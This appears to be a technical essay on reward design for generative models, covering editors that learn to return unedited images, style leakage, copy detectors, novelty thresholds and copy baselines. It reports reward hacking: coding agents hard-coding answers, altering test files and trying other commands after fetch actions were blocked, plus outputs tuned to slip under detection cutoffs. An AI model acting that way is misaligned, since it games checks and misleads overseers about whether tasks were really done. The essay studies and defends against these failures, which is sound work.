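
Someone who asks an image editor to turn a red car blue expects the street, the driver and the shape of the car to stay the same. Graders for image edits therefore often include a *source-preservation check*, which tests whether the output keeps the parts of the source that should not change.

The content-preservation check catches a model that copies the exemplar's content, but not one that copies the input. Suppose the task is to repaint a photograph of a teapot in the style of a painting that shows a car. If the model copies the car along with the style, the output fails the check because the teapot is gone. But the unedited photograph passes perfectly, so a model rewarded for preservation can earn that reward by changing nothing. Similarly, an untranslated sentence can satisfy a translation metric that compares only meaning.

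### An editor that stopped editing

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Critic*, ran into this problem with FIRM, their set of graders for image editing and generation. The editing grader gives two scores from 1 to 5. *Execution* measures how accurately the edit follows the instruction, and *consistency* measures how well it preserves everything the instruction left alone. The researchers rescaled both scores to run from 0 to 1 and began with equal weights:

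reward = 0.5 × consistency + 0.5 × execution

They used this reward to train Qwen-Image-Edit-2509, an open image editor. Consistency was much easier to raise than execution, and the model ended up returning pictures almost identical to the ones it received. Raising the weight on execution to 0.6 helped, though only slightly by the researchers' account. They then replaced the sum with a product:

reward = execution × (0.6 + 0.4 × consistency)

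The table applies the three formulas to some invented scores.

| Output | Consistency | Execution | Equal weights | Execution at 0.6 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited picture | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Weak honest edit | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Weaker honest edit | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Good edit | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Instruction followed, rest of the picture lost | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

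With equal weights, an edit beats the unedited picture only if it gains more in execution than it loses in consistency. The weak edit gains 0.4 and loses 0.5, so the unedited picture wins. With execution weighted at 0.6, an edit wins if it gains more than two-thirds of what it loses, which the weak edit does but the weaker one does not. If the two scores are multiplied instead, the unedited picture scores zero, so any edit that makes some progress on the instruction beats it.

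The good edit scores highest under all three formulas. But under the sums, a model that can't yet make good edits gets more reward for leaving the picture alone than for trying to edit it.

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained editors on two benchmarks. On GEdit-Bench, the edit score measures both how well the editor follows the instruction and how well it preserves the rest of the picture. The quality score measures only how good the result looks.

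| Reward | GEdit edit score | GEdit quality | GEdit overall | ImgEdit overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 | 4.35 |
| Equal weights | 0.94 | 8.71 | 1.06 | 2.17 |
| Execution at 0.6 | 6.78 | 8.25 | 6.51 | 3.73 |
| Product | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 | 4.42 |

The change to 0.6 had a larger effect than "slightly" suggests, raising the overall GEdit score from 1.06 to 6.51, which was still lower than the score without training. The equal-weight model had the best quality score, presumably because an untouched photograph has few visible flaws, so a separate reward for image quality would not have discouraged the copying.

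The formula mattered more than the grader in these experiments. When Zhao and colleagues replaced their own grader with general-purpose models of 8 and 32 billion parameters, the trained editors scored 7.69 and 7.65 overall on GEdit, slightly above the untrained editor.

Like the gate in *DivRL*, the product makes credit for one quality depend on another, but only in one direction. An output that follows the instruction but destroys the rest of the picture still gets 0.6, while a half-finished edit that preserves everything gets 0.5. The benchmark results show no sign that the model exploited this in 150 training steps, although it might in a longer run.

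Zhao and colleagues used the same kind of formula against a different hack when they trained a model to generate pictures from text. Rewarded only for following the prompt, the model answered short prompts with black silhouettes of the requested objects. Multiplying the prompt-following score by 0.4 + 0.6 × image quality largely solved the problem.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EditScore*, had already used multiplication in an editing reward. Their grader gives one score from 0 to 25 for following the instruction while preserving the rest, and another for image quality. The final score is the geometric mean:

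final score = √(edit score × quality score)

If the grader detects that a flawless photograph is unedited and gives it an edit score of 0, the overall reward is also 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 12.5. Training with this reward raised the overall GEdit score of OmniGen2, another open editor, from 6.28 to 6.68.

However, multiplication makes errors in the edit score more harmful. In one case, an editor told to make a man handsome subtly smoothed his skin. EditScore reported no visible difference and gave an edit score of 0, the same as for an untouched picture. In another, the editor was told to remove a radiator and turn a cat brown. It removed the radiator but left orange blotches on the cat, and EditScore gave the result 22 out of 25. A model trained on such scores could learn to avoid subtle edits and leave complicated ones unfinished.

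### Telling intended changes from damage

A grader has to judge preservation in light of the instruction, because the same change can be right in one task and wrong in another. Small changes are easy to miss, even for experts. When Luo and colleagues had experts rank edits for consistency alone, their rankings matched completely 82.9% of the time. Pairs of experts who discussed each edit matched other pairs 95.0% of the time.

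To produce FIRM's training data, a vision-language model first listed the obvious and subtle differences between the source picture and the edited one. A second model then assigned scores using the list, both pictures and the instruction. Zhao and colleagues chose this order because models asked for a verdict often overlooked details that they noticed when asked for a description.

An 8-billion-parameter grader was trained on 370,000 scoring examples. On a 1-to-5 scale, its consistency scores differed from human scores by an average of 0.73, compared with 1.12 before training. Its execution scores differed by an average of 0.53. Gemini 3 Pro did about as well on execution (0.54) and better on consistency (0.57).

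Another approach is to work out where the edit should be. *PreserveReward* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader called SpatialReward, which predicts the edited region and uses it to guide the comparison with the source. SourceReward uses a network whose attention centers on the edit, and judges both how well the edit follows the instruction and how well it preserves the source. It was trained on preferences combined from several judges.

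PreserveReward scores only preservation. Given the instruction and both pictures, it writes out its reasoning and then a score from 0 to 25. During training, two teacher versions of the model get matching close-ups from the two pictures, which reveal small changes in texture or identity. One teacher also gets the full pictures, so it can judge whether a change fits the instruction. Training moves the model's predictions toward a teacher's, except when both teachers would move them away from the reference scores in the training data. Once trained, the model needs only the full pictures.

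The table shows how often graders agreed with people about which of two edits better preserved the source. The single-run figures come from Li and colleagues, and the four-run averages come from Luo and colleagues, whose benchmark both teams used.

| Grader | Objects | Appearance | Scene | Advanced | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRM-8B | 46.2% | 47.4% | 57.7% | 63.5% | 53.7% |
| EditScore-7B, one run | 58.5% | 61.2% | 73.5% | 50.3% | 59.1% |
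| EditScore-7B, four runs | 66.6% | 73.0% | 83.5% | 69.3% | 72.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80.9% | 83.9% | 75.7% | 86.5% | 82.7% |
| PreserveReward-9B | 78.3% | 81.4% | 79.5% | 82.0% | 80.6% |
| PreserveReward-27B | 82.9% | 84.9% | 82.6% | 86.9% | 84.7% |

PreserveReward-27B also did best on two other benchmarks, with 84.6% and 80.7%. Its lead over the older graders comes partly from how the test counts ties. If a grader gives two edits the same score but people preferred one of them, the test counts the pair as wrong. FIRM's five-point scale probably produces many ties, and averaging four runs of EditScore would break some. With four runs, EditScore-7B did slightly better than PreserveReward-27B on scene edits.

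Some correct edits change almost every pixel. Turning a daytime photograph into a night scene darkens the faces, buildings and sky, but the people should still be recognizable. Predicting the edited region helps little here, because that region is the whole picture. Li and colleagues warn that graders can mistake intended changes for damage.

The closest evidence on such edits is in the appearance and scene columns. The appearance column includes changes of style and overall tone and smaller edits such as recoloring an object, and the scene column includes new backgrounds. PreserveReward-27B was wrong on 15.1% of the appearance pairs and 17.4% of the scene pairs, and FIRM-8B was wrong on 52.6% and 42.3%. These errors include both damage the graders missed and good edits they penalized, so the rate of wrongly penalized edits is unknown.

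Li and colleagues also used PreserveReward's scores to train Qwen-Image-2.1 with GRPO, sampling 16 edits per instruction. Preservation scores improved from 8.86 to 8.99 and from 8.83 to 9.02 on two benchmarks scored out of 10, and from 3.67 to 4.07 on a third benchmark scored out of 5.

An unedited picture would get the maximum score on all three measures. Li and colleagues did not report how well the trained model followed instructions, so we can't rule out from the scores that it edited less after training, as Zhao and colleagues' model did. The sample pictures Li and colleagues describe show completed edits, so the model probably did not stop editing altogether.

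### Borrowing a style without its subject

In *style transfer*, the exemplar should supply its colors, brushwork and texture, but not its objects. Researchers call it *content leakage* when the exemplar's objects or layout appear in the output. Many recent studies specify the content with a text prompt instead of a source picture, so they test whether the output shows the subject named in the prompt.

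*Only-Style* (Aravanis, Filntisis and colleagues, 2025) measured leakage with CLIP, which can compare a picture with text. The score is the cosine similarity between the output and the name of the exemplar's subject. If the exemplar shows a cat and the prompt asks for a train, the score measures how closely the train picture matches the word "cat".

Pictures generated without an exemplar scored 0.21, which represents no leakage, and pictures of the exemplar's subject scored 0.28, which represents full leakage. StyleAligned, a widely used method that lets the new picture draw on the exemplar's internal features, scored 0.231, or 30% of the way from no leakage to full leakage. The researchers' own method scored 0.215, or 7% of the way. The 30% is an average, so it could mean slight leakage in every picture or complete leakage in some.

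To detect subtler cases, Aravanis and colleagues used a vision-language model to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a train picture contained a cat. The answer was no for 58.3% of StyleAligned's pictures and 83.0% of those made with their own method. It was no for only 83.3% of pictures made without an exemplar, so about one picture in six failed the test even without leakage.

A method can also have a low leakage rate because it draws very little of anything. Pictures from CSGO, another style-transfer method, scored 90.8% on this question, better than pictures made without an exemplar. But the model found the requested subject in only 73.2% of CSGO's pictures, versus 96.3% of those made without an exemplar.

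Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStyle*, compared the output with both subjects:

leakage difference = similarity to the exemplar's subject − similarity to the requested subject

The study paired 24 exemplars with ten prompts for unrelated things, so that the exemplar's subject wouldn't overlap with the prompt's. A picture counted as leaked if it scored as more similar to the exemplar's subject than to the prompt's.

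This test catches pictures in which the exemplar's subject replaces the requested one, but it can miss blends of the two. Suppose a teapot with the outline of a car has a similarity of 0.26 to "teapot" and 0.24 to "car". The car score minus the teapot score is −0.02, so the picture passes, although Aravanis and colleagues' score of 0.24 would indicate considerable leakage.

The table shows some of the results. Style similarity is the DINO similarity between the output and the exemplar. Researchers use the same kind of score for pictures of a given subject.

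| Method | Style similarity | Pictures with leakage |
|---|---|---|
| IP-Adapter | 0.518 | 100% |
| SafeStyle | 0.474 | 0.8% |
| StyleAligned | 0.399 | 25.8% |
| DEADiff | 0.384 | 0.4% |
| InstantStyle | 0.361 | 36.4% |
| CleanStyle | 0.349 | 0% |
| StyleID | 0.276 | 0% |

IP-Adapter, which feeds the exemplar to the image generator alongside the prompt, scored highest on style similarity, even though all its pictures looked more like the exemplar's subject than the requested subject. Yang and colleagues attributed its lead to copying.

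### The cost of suppressing leakage

Removing every feature associated with the exemplar's subject also removes some of the exemplar's style, because the two overlap. The folds in a picture of a paper bird, for example, define both the bird and the paper-craft style. When Yang and colleagues removed all such features, leakage fell from 27.9% to 0.8%, but style similarity also fell, from 0.485 to 0.445. Their full method protects features that also carry style and limits how strongly the exemplar can influence the generated picture. It reached the same 0.8% leakage with a style similarity of 0.474.

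Part of the apparent loss arises because DINO similarity, used to score style, also rewards shared content. Aravanis and colleagues showed this by generating the same subject in different styles, such as a bear as folk art and as a tribal tattoo. These sets scored 0.326 for style consistency, not far below the 0.345 for the group's own style-transfer method and 0.372 for StyleAligned. A method that stops copying the bear will therefore lose style points even if it reproduces the style perfectly.

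People seem willing to accept a lower style score in exchange for less leakage. In a user study by Aravanis and colleagues, participants judged style, fit to the prompt and overall quality together. They chose the researchers' method 357 times and StyleAligned 137 times, even though StyleAligned had the higher style score.

In *Less is More*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to correct the style score by subtracting leakage from the output's similarity to the exemplar. They measured leakage as the output's similarity to the name of the exemplar's subject, adjusted for the exemplar's similarity to that name. If they adjusted by dividing the first similarity by the second, a copy's similarity to the exemplar and its leakage are both 1, so its style score is 0.

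The corrected score still ranked methods differently than people did. InstantStyle had the highest style score, 0.290, but received only 8.3% of the preferences in a user study. The paper's own method, which sets the features most closely tied to the exemplar's subject to zero, scored 0.273 and received 36.7%. It also had less leakage, 0.478 compared with 0.596, so people may penalize leakage more heavily than the score does by subtracting it once.

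In *CLeaR*, Zhou and Chen (2026) call the trade-off between style match and leakage the "leakage-degradation dilemma". They compared eight existing methods, using a network trained to recognize style to score style match and a language model to rate freedom from leakage from 1 to 5. Attention Distillation had the best style match, 0.630, but the worst leakage rating, 1.84. StyleAligned had the best leakage rating, 3.85, but the worst style match, 0.206.

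The paper's own method beat all eight on both measures, with 0.682 and 4.16, so the trade-off isn't a fixed limit. The method changes the target the output must match. A program first generates a picture from a written description of the exemplar's content. The method then subtracts that picture's features from the exemplar's and removes whatever still points in the same direction as the picture's features.

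In a simplified example with two features, suppose the exemplar has a value of 3 for "contains a tree" and 4 for "starry brushstrokes", and the generated picture of a tree has 3 and 0. The target is then 0 and 4. A copy of the exemplar is 3 units from the target, while a picture with the brushstrokes and no tree matches it exactly. Real features don't separate this neatly, and the method removes only what the description mentions. When Zhou and Chen left the tree out of the description, it reappeared in the picture their method uses as a style guide.

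These studies mostly use leakage scores to evaluate methods, not to train models. Aravanis and colleagues use a leakage detector during generation to find how strongly the exemplar can influence the picture without detectable leakage. Zhou and Chen come closest to optimizing a score, because they adjust each picture toward the style target during the last tenth of the generation steps. Some of the networks that guide those adjustments also supply the evaluation scores, although they report similar trends with networks their method did not use.

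Therefore, none of this work shows how a model would respond to reinforcement learning on these scores. A reward for DINO similarity would probably favor outputs like IP-Adapter's. Penalizing only leakage would have the same flaw as rewarding consistency in editing, because a model could avoid the penalty by ignoring the exemplar's style.

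## Detecting copies and setting novelty thresholds

Many of the developers described so far did not discover that their grader favored copies until a model had learned to produce them. A *copy baseline* can reveal this weakness before training. The developer makes copies by hand, submits them to the grader and compares their scores with those of honest work. During training, a detector can check each output for excessive similarity to the exemplar or the source, but rewording a text or mirroring a picture often gets past it.

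### Scoring hand-made copies

*MICo-150K* (Wei, Cen and colleagues, 2025) presents a grader for pictures that combine several source images, such as a person and a street. The grader multiplies three scores: the share of source items that appear in the picture, how well the picture matches the prompt and a human-checked example, and visual quality. Pasting should earn full marks on the first score, so the researchers cut people and objects out of their source images and pasted them onto scenes in 20 test cases. These composites got full marks on the first score but averaged 14.16 out of 100 overall, compared with 51.76 for the best model.

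Whether 14.16 is low enough depends on the model in training. Two open models, BLIP3-o and Lumina-DiMOO, averaged 2.2 and 4.3 on the full benchmark before they were trained for this task. The comparison is rough because the composites covered only two kinds of task, but a model that weak might well score higher by pasting than by attempting the task. The composites were also crude, with no attempt to match the lighting, so a model that learned to blend its pasted objects could score above 14.16.

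*EgoForge* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward for first-person videos of everyday tasks by repeating a picture of the finished task for the length of a clip. This still video scored 0.82 for matching the target picture but only 0.21 for a plausible sequence of events and 0.30 for keeping the original scene. Its total was 0.44, compared with a median of 0.68 for generated videos.

That rules out only the simplest kind of copy. Shen and colleagues did not report how many generated videos scored below 0.44, or how a video would score if it began with the right scene and then faded into the target picture.

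The same procedure works for text, code and images:

1. Choose at least 50 tasks, including some whose exemplar closely resembles the source.
2. Make the three kinds of copy in the table below for each task.
3. Score the copies with the complete reward, including format checks, gates and penalties.
4. Score several outputs from the model you are about to train on the same tasks.
5. Count the tasks on which a copy beats the average of the model's own outputs.
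6. Find out which part of the reward stopped the other copies, improve them on that point and score them again.
7. Repeat the test whenever the reward changes.

| Kind of copy | Text | Code | Images and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | The source sentence or the reference answer | The reference program | The reference photograph, or one frame repeated |
| Lightly disguised | A few words replaced | Variables renamed | The picture cropped or mirrored |
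| With a token sign of work | A new opening sentence before copied text | A trivial new function added | The subject pasted onto a new background |

The fourth step matters because a copy can score far below the world's best model and still score highest in its GRPO group.

The fifth step uses a count because an average can hide the few tasks where copying works. The number of tasks also matters. If none of 20 copies wins, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. If none of 100 copies wins, that upper limit falls to 3%.

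When the task is a light edit, the useful comparison is between the total scores of the unchanged source and a modest but genuine edit.

### Thresholds for text

A *novelty threshold* is a limit on how similar an output may be to an exemplar. For text, the simplest measures of similarity are the length of the longest word sequence that appears in both and the fraction of n-grams they have in common.

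The share of matching five-word sequences and the length of the longest shared passage can each miss copying that the other detects. Suppose a 400-word answer contains one 60-word passage copied from the exemplar. Only 14% of its five-word sequences match, but the longest shared passage is conspicuous. If the answer instead copies the whole exemplar and replaces every tenth word, no shared passage is longer than nine words, but about half of the five-word sequences match.

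Thorough rewording defeats both n-gram matching and embedding comparison. Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*, had language models paraphrase paragraphs from one scientific paper and insert them into another. They compared a 2012 detector that looks for overlapping n-grams with one that compares paragraph embeddings from the Linq model. In the table, recall is the share of the plagiarized text that a detector found, and precision is the share of the flagged text that was plagiarized.

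| Detector | Test data | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram overlap | 2012 | 35% | 99% |
| N-gram overlap | 2025, reworded by language models | 8% | 59% |
| Linq embeddings | 2012 | 45% | 71% |
| Linq embeddings | 2025, reworded by language models | 82% | 58% |

On the 2025 data, embeddings found ten times as much of the copied text, but 42% of what they flagged had not been copied. That share would be higher in a collection with less plagiarism, since about three-quarters of these document pairs contained some. The embedding cutoff also came from training data of the same kind, which may partly explain why the detector did less well on the older collection.

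Word overlap is still useful for finding the likely source of a copy. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu et al., 2026) describes a contest in which entrants searched 100,000 papers for the two to four that a language model had merged into one. One team's system found 43% of the sources in its top ten results using embeddings alone, and 61% when it added word matching.

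The winning team also combined the two methods and reached 85%. It searched for one sentence at a time, which worked better than any longer passage it tried. The organizers noticed that language models rarely change numbers when they paraphrase, so matching numbers are another sign of copying. This evidence is weak, though, because two honest accounts of the same experiment will share its numbers.

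### Thresholds for code

Detectors of copied code usually ignore names and layout. JPlag, a widely used plagiarism checker, converts each program into tokens that represent its grammar, then calculates how much of the two token sequences is covered by matching runs. Other tools compare syntax trees, which show how a program's parts nest. The DiffBLEU cutoff for memorized patches uses both words and syntax.

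In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to rewrite open-source Python projects with access to the original code. The table uses their main cutoff of 25% JPlag similarity.

| Comparison with JPlag | Number | Median similarity | At or above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite with new names but the same files | 5 | 64% | 4 |
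| Rewrite in another programming style, same files | 5 | 51% | 4 |
| Rewrite with a new architecture | 54 | 12.6% | 12 |
| Pairs of rewrites of different projects | 1,215 | 3.0% | 0 |

JPlag usually detected copies changed only by renaming. Rewrites that used a new architecture fell below the similarity cutoff 78% of the time, and 22 of those 54 rewrites were at most 10.5% similar to their originals, which was the highest similarity found between unrelated programs.

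Whether these rewrites count as misses depends on the purpose of the check. A developer who only wants to stop near-copies may accept a complete redesign, because the agent has done real work. But JPlag can't establish that the agent worked independently. The maintainer of chardet, a Python library, cited a maximum similarity of 1.29% in a licensing dispute over such a rewrite. Moumoula and colleagues point out that this figure is consistent with the new code being either written independently or derived from the original.

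A stricter rule can nearly eliminate false alarms. To find one, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *LiCoEval*, had a model complete 10,000 functions from its training data and 10,000 it had never seen. Some of its versions of the unseen functions matched the originals perfectly, so similarity alone could not prove copying. The researchers therefore flagged a function only if it met four conditions:

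- The original has more than 10 lines.
- The original has a complexity score above 3, which means it contains several branches or loops.
- Text similarity is above 0.6.
- At least one comment is identical.

The rule flagged 24 of the familiar functions and none of the unseen ones. In fresh samples from two models, it flagged 33 functions, all from the training data. On average, eight programmers and lawyers judged that 32 of the 33 could not be independent work.

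The rule's miss rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the other 9,976 familiar functions the model had copied rather than worked out. But a model can get a copy past the rule just by deleting the comments.

### Thresholds for images

Image detectors flag pairs of pictures whose vectors are close. In *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation*, Chen, Vice and colleagues (2026) combined three kinds of image features into one similarity score. They chose a cutoff of 0.938 because it gave the highest accuracy on 200 copied pairs and 1,000 other pairs of the same general subject.

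They didn't report false alarms or misses at that cutoff. Accuracy is a poor substitute because a detector that never flagged anything would be 83% accurate on this set. They did report how the score changed when they altered one picture in each of two copied pairs.

| Change | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.974 | 1.000 |
| 20% crop | 0.970 | 0.962 |
| 30° rotation | 0.939 | 0.944 |
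| Left–right flip | 0.886 | 0.969 |
| Upside-down flip | 0.857 | 0.898 |
| 10% of the picture covered | 0.748 | 0.852 |

Chen and colleagues wrote that the second pair was still judged a copy after every change because all its scores stayed above 0.85. But the cutoff is 0.938, so the detector would miss the upside-down and partly covered copies. When five kinds of noise and blur are included, 10 of the 20 altered copies across the two pairs fell below the cutoff.

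Lowering the cutoff enough to catch an upside-down copy, which scored 0.857, would create false alarms. In another example, four pictures that the detector had classed as non-copies scored between 0.850 and 0.878 against a generated image. A better fix is to also compare the output with mirrored and rotated versions of the exemplar, which takes more computing but leaves the cutoff unchanged.

### Setting the cutoff from honest work

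A sensible cutoff depends on how similar honest work is to the exemplar. A developer can collect answers from people, or from a model that has never seen the exemplar, and set the cutoff above nearly all of their similarity scores. If none of about 300 independent answers scores above the cutoff, the developer can be 95% confident that it wrongly flags fewer than 1% of honest answers.

These answers have to address the same task. Moumoula and colleagues measured what share of an original project's outside software libraries also appeared in other programs. Unrelated projects used 10% of them, and the agents' rewrites used 54%. One of the researchers also wrote an independent version of each project, and those used 54% too. The agents' higher overlap is therefore not strong evidence of copying, since a face-swapping program, for example, needs much the same libraries whoever writes it.

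Those independent versions can't be used to set a JPlag cutoff, because the researchers accepted them only if they scored 0% against the original. The 25% limit therefore remains untested on ordinary honest work.

Short outputs need separate treatment because they can match an exemplar without being copied. There are few natural ways to write a simple bug fix or to state that water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level. *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?* (2025) ignores code matches shorter than 20 tokens, or about five lines, because they can occur by chance. It notes that earlier studies used minimums of 20 to 50 tokens.

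I would not flag single matches for outputs below a minimum length. The match rate over many tasks is more informative. If independent programmers reproduce the developer's short fix 10% of the time and the model does so 40% of the time, the gap deserves an explanation, even though any one match could have occurred without copying.

Longer code has no agreed cutoff either. *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) reports its results at every cutoff from 0.7 upward in steps of 0.05, so readers can see whether a conclusion depends on the cutoff.

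### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector makes mostly false accusations when copies are rare. Suppose 2% of outputs are copies, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of honest outputs. Among 1,000 outputs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Honest outputs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 68 flags (28%) are correct. Catching the one remaining copy would raise that share only to 29%. To reach 90%, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.2%.

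A copying rate of 2% is realistic. Xu and colleagues flagged 0.88% to 2.01% of the functions written by the strongest models they tested, and their strict rule probably missed some copies.

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested three coding agents on programming problems where they could see the tests and expected answers, and so could copy the answers into their programs. The researchers kept some other tests hidden and treated a program as suspicious if it passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one.

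The hidden tests flagged nine of the 435 programs written for 145 clearly specified problems. Two were clear reward hacks, three used crude shortcuts, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. The hidden tests missed three of the five clear hacks. Two of those three failed the visible tests anyway, and in the third the agent had altered a test file, which a simple check for edited files would catch.

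The share of correct flags also changes with the task. OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers on 1 of the 145 clear problems but on 4 of 9 problems whose tests rejected valid solutions. At the error rates in the table above, about 12% of a detector's flags would be correct on the first group and about 94% on the second. A developer therefore can't assume that a detector's precision on one dataset will hold on another.

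A second detector can reduce false flags. If it had the same error rates and examined the 68 flagged outputs, it would flag about 18 copies and two or three honest outputs, so 88% of its flags would be right. This assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, but two measures of word overlap would tend to flag the same honest sentences.

### Filter, penalty or monitor

A developer can use the same detector to remove examples from the training data, lower the reward for suspicious outputs, or alert people without affecting training.

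Filtering tolerates false alarms best. In the example above, it would discard 49 honest outputs, or 5% of them, and leave one copy among the remaining 932. The discarded honest outputs would be those that most resemble the exemplar, which may include the most conventional good answers. Wei and colleagues had annotators do part of this job by looking for extracted components that were merely pasted from the original photograph and rewriting the instructions to get better ones.

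A penalty is riskier because each false alarm teaches the model to avoid honest work. It also changes which output scores best. Suppose *s* is similarity to the exemplar, *c* is the limit and *k* is the strength of the penalty:

reward = *s* − *k* × max(0, *s* − *c*)

The table sets the limit at 0.8.

| Output | Similarity | Reward, *k* = 0.5 | Reward, *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
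| Disguised copy at the limit | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Exact copy | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

An exact copy still scores highest if *k* is below 1. If *k* is above 1, the highest score goes to output exactly at the similarity limit, so training favors copies altered just enough to stay within it. Raising *k* further doesn't change this. The developer has to stop rewarding similarity beyond the level that honest work reaches, or reward something other than similarity.

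None of these studies trained a model against a novelty threshold and measured how many outputs ended up just below it, so this prediction rests on the arithmetic. There is evidence that outputs below a limit can be easy to find. Moumoula and colleagues ran each of 18 combinations of agent and project three times with the same instructions, which did not tell the agents to avoid detection. In every combination, at least one rewrite fell below 25% similarity. Reinforcement learning would therefore have had plenty of low-similarity rewrites to reinforce.

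There is more direct evidence that models make their output different just for the sake of being different. A model can satisfy a reward for novelty by doing the task badly, as the picture generator rewarded only for novelty did when it lost its subjects' identifying features. Xu and colleagues warn that chaotic, faulty code also looks original. Changing one word still earns substantial credit from some paraphrase scores that penalize copying, such as BERT-iBLEU.

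A model that copies less can also follow its prompts less closely, even when it was not trained with a penalty for copying. Chen and colleagues trained an image generator with varied captions to discourage memorization. Its copy rate was 2.6%, compared with 3.2% to 7.4% for three other generators, but its pictures matched their prompts the worst, with a CLIP score of 23.1 against 27.8 to 33.2. The models differed in other ways, so the captions may not explain the whole gap.

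Penalties can still be useful as one part of a reward. Shen and colleagues lowered the reward when lighting or background objects from the target picture carried over into a video that was supposed to take place elsewhere. Removing the scene score that included this penalty made the trained model worse on all seven measures. That score also rewarded a stable background, so the penalty's contribution is unclear.

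If a monitor is kept out of training, the model isn't directly trained to evade it. But someone has to read 68 outputs to find 19 copies. Gabor and colleagues used hidden tests, model judges and a check for edited files outside training, then reviewed 27 suspicious cases by hand. They found the judges highly effective on clear problems. But they assumed that nearly all the unflagged programs were legitimate, so the number of hacks that every check missed is unknown.

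A monitor loses some of its independence if the developer repeatedly picks the model version with the fewest flags, because that also selects for copies the monitor can't detect. I would prefer to filter the clearest copies, keep any penalty mild, and reserve a different kind of detector for monitoring. For example, if word overlap is in the reward, the developer can use embeddings and a sample of human reviews to check whether the model has only learned to reword.

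| Check | What it catches | What it misses | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made copies | Rewards that favor copying, before training | Copies nobody thought to make | The full grader and samples from the model |
| Shared passages and n-grams | Word-for-word copying | Thorough rewording | The exemplar and the source |
| Text embeddings | Much reworded copying | Copies below the cutoff, unless it is low enough to flag honest text too | Honest texts on the same subjects |
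| Token or syntax similarity for code | Renaming and light edits | Redesigned programs | Independent solutions to the same tasks |
| Strict rule with shared comments | Long, distinctive copied functions | Short copies and copies without comments | Code known to be outside the training data |
| Image copy detection | Near-duplicates and modest crops | Some flipped, noisy or partly covered copies | Altered copies and similar honest pictures |
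| Held-out target | Pasting from the reference | Memorized targets | A second true example |
| Source-preservation check | Damage to what should stay | An unedited source | The source and the instruction |
| Hidden tests | Some answers copied from visible tests | Shortcuts that also pass the hidden tests | Tests the model can't read |
| Human review | Disguises that automatic checks miss | Copies outside the sample | Time, and clear rules on permitted copying |

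## The trade-offs in training frontier models

A developer whose grader favors copies can add the checks described above or switch to a different kind of grader. Every kind has drawbacks and leaves some way to score well without doing the task.

### What developers disclose

At least three developers have described rewards that compare a model's output with a reference. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for matching the final answer to a mathematics problem, Nvidia rewarded similarity to a software developer's patch, and Tencent rewarded translations for sharing key terms with a human translation. None of the prompts included the reference. Nvidia also scored unchanged code 0, which guards directly against copying the source.

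These accounts cover particular tasks, so they don't show how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google divide their training between reference answers, tests and judges. OpenAI credits the better alignment of GPT-6 Astra partly to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning". Neither that phrase nor the company's guide for customers indicates whether the graders used reference answers.

Alibaba's Qwen team has disclosed a problem closer to copying. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recounts that after the team blocked some of the GitHub actions that let coding agents fetch existing fixes, the agents tried other commands. Dropping similarity scores would not have removed the incentive to copy, because a published fix usually passes tests too.

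### Four kinds of grader

Besides similarity scores, execution tests and judges with a reference answer, developers can grade answers with a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for one prompt. A language model checks the answer against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) analyzed rubrics for 500 prompts, with an average of about 26 criteria per rubric.

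| Grader | Cost | Density of signal | What a copy can earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to an exemplar | Low: one good answer per task and a quick calculation | High: almost every output gets a different score | Top marks for the exemplar, and high marks for a source that resembles it |
| Execution tests | High: a working copy of every program | Low on hard tasks, where most attempts fail | Full marks for the original program or a recited fix, unless another rule excludes it |
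| Judge with a reference | Medium: a reference and a model's verdict on each output | Low to medium: often only two or three possible scores | Full marks for the reference, but usually little for the prompt |
| Rubric | Medium to high: written criteria and a capable judge | High: many separate verdicts on each output | High marks for any answer from which someone wrote the criteria |

Reward density matters because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all receive the same reward. If a model passes the tests on 1% of its attempts, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no success. At a 10% pass rate, that share falls to 19%.

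A similarity score would vary across the 16 attempts in nearly every group, but it might rank a wrong patch above a correct one, as in the earlier bug-fix example. So tests are the better main reward when a developer has the resources for them and the model can sometimes pass them. Most open-ended questions have no tests, so the developer has to choose between an exemplar, a judge and a rubric.

### From an exemplar to a checklist

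A rubric can give full marks to a good answer that shares no wording with the exemplar, but also to a bad answer that contains every item it lists.

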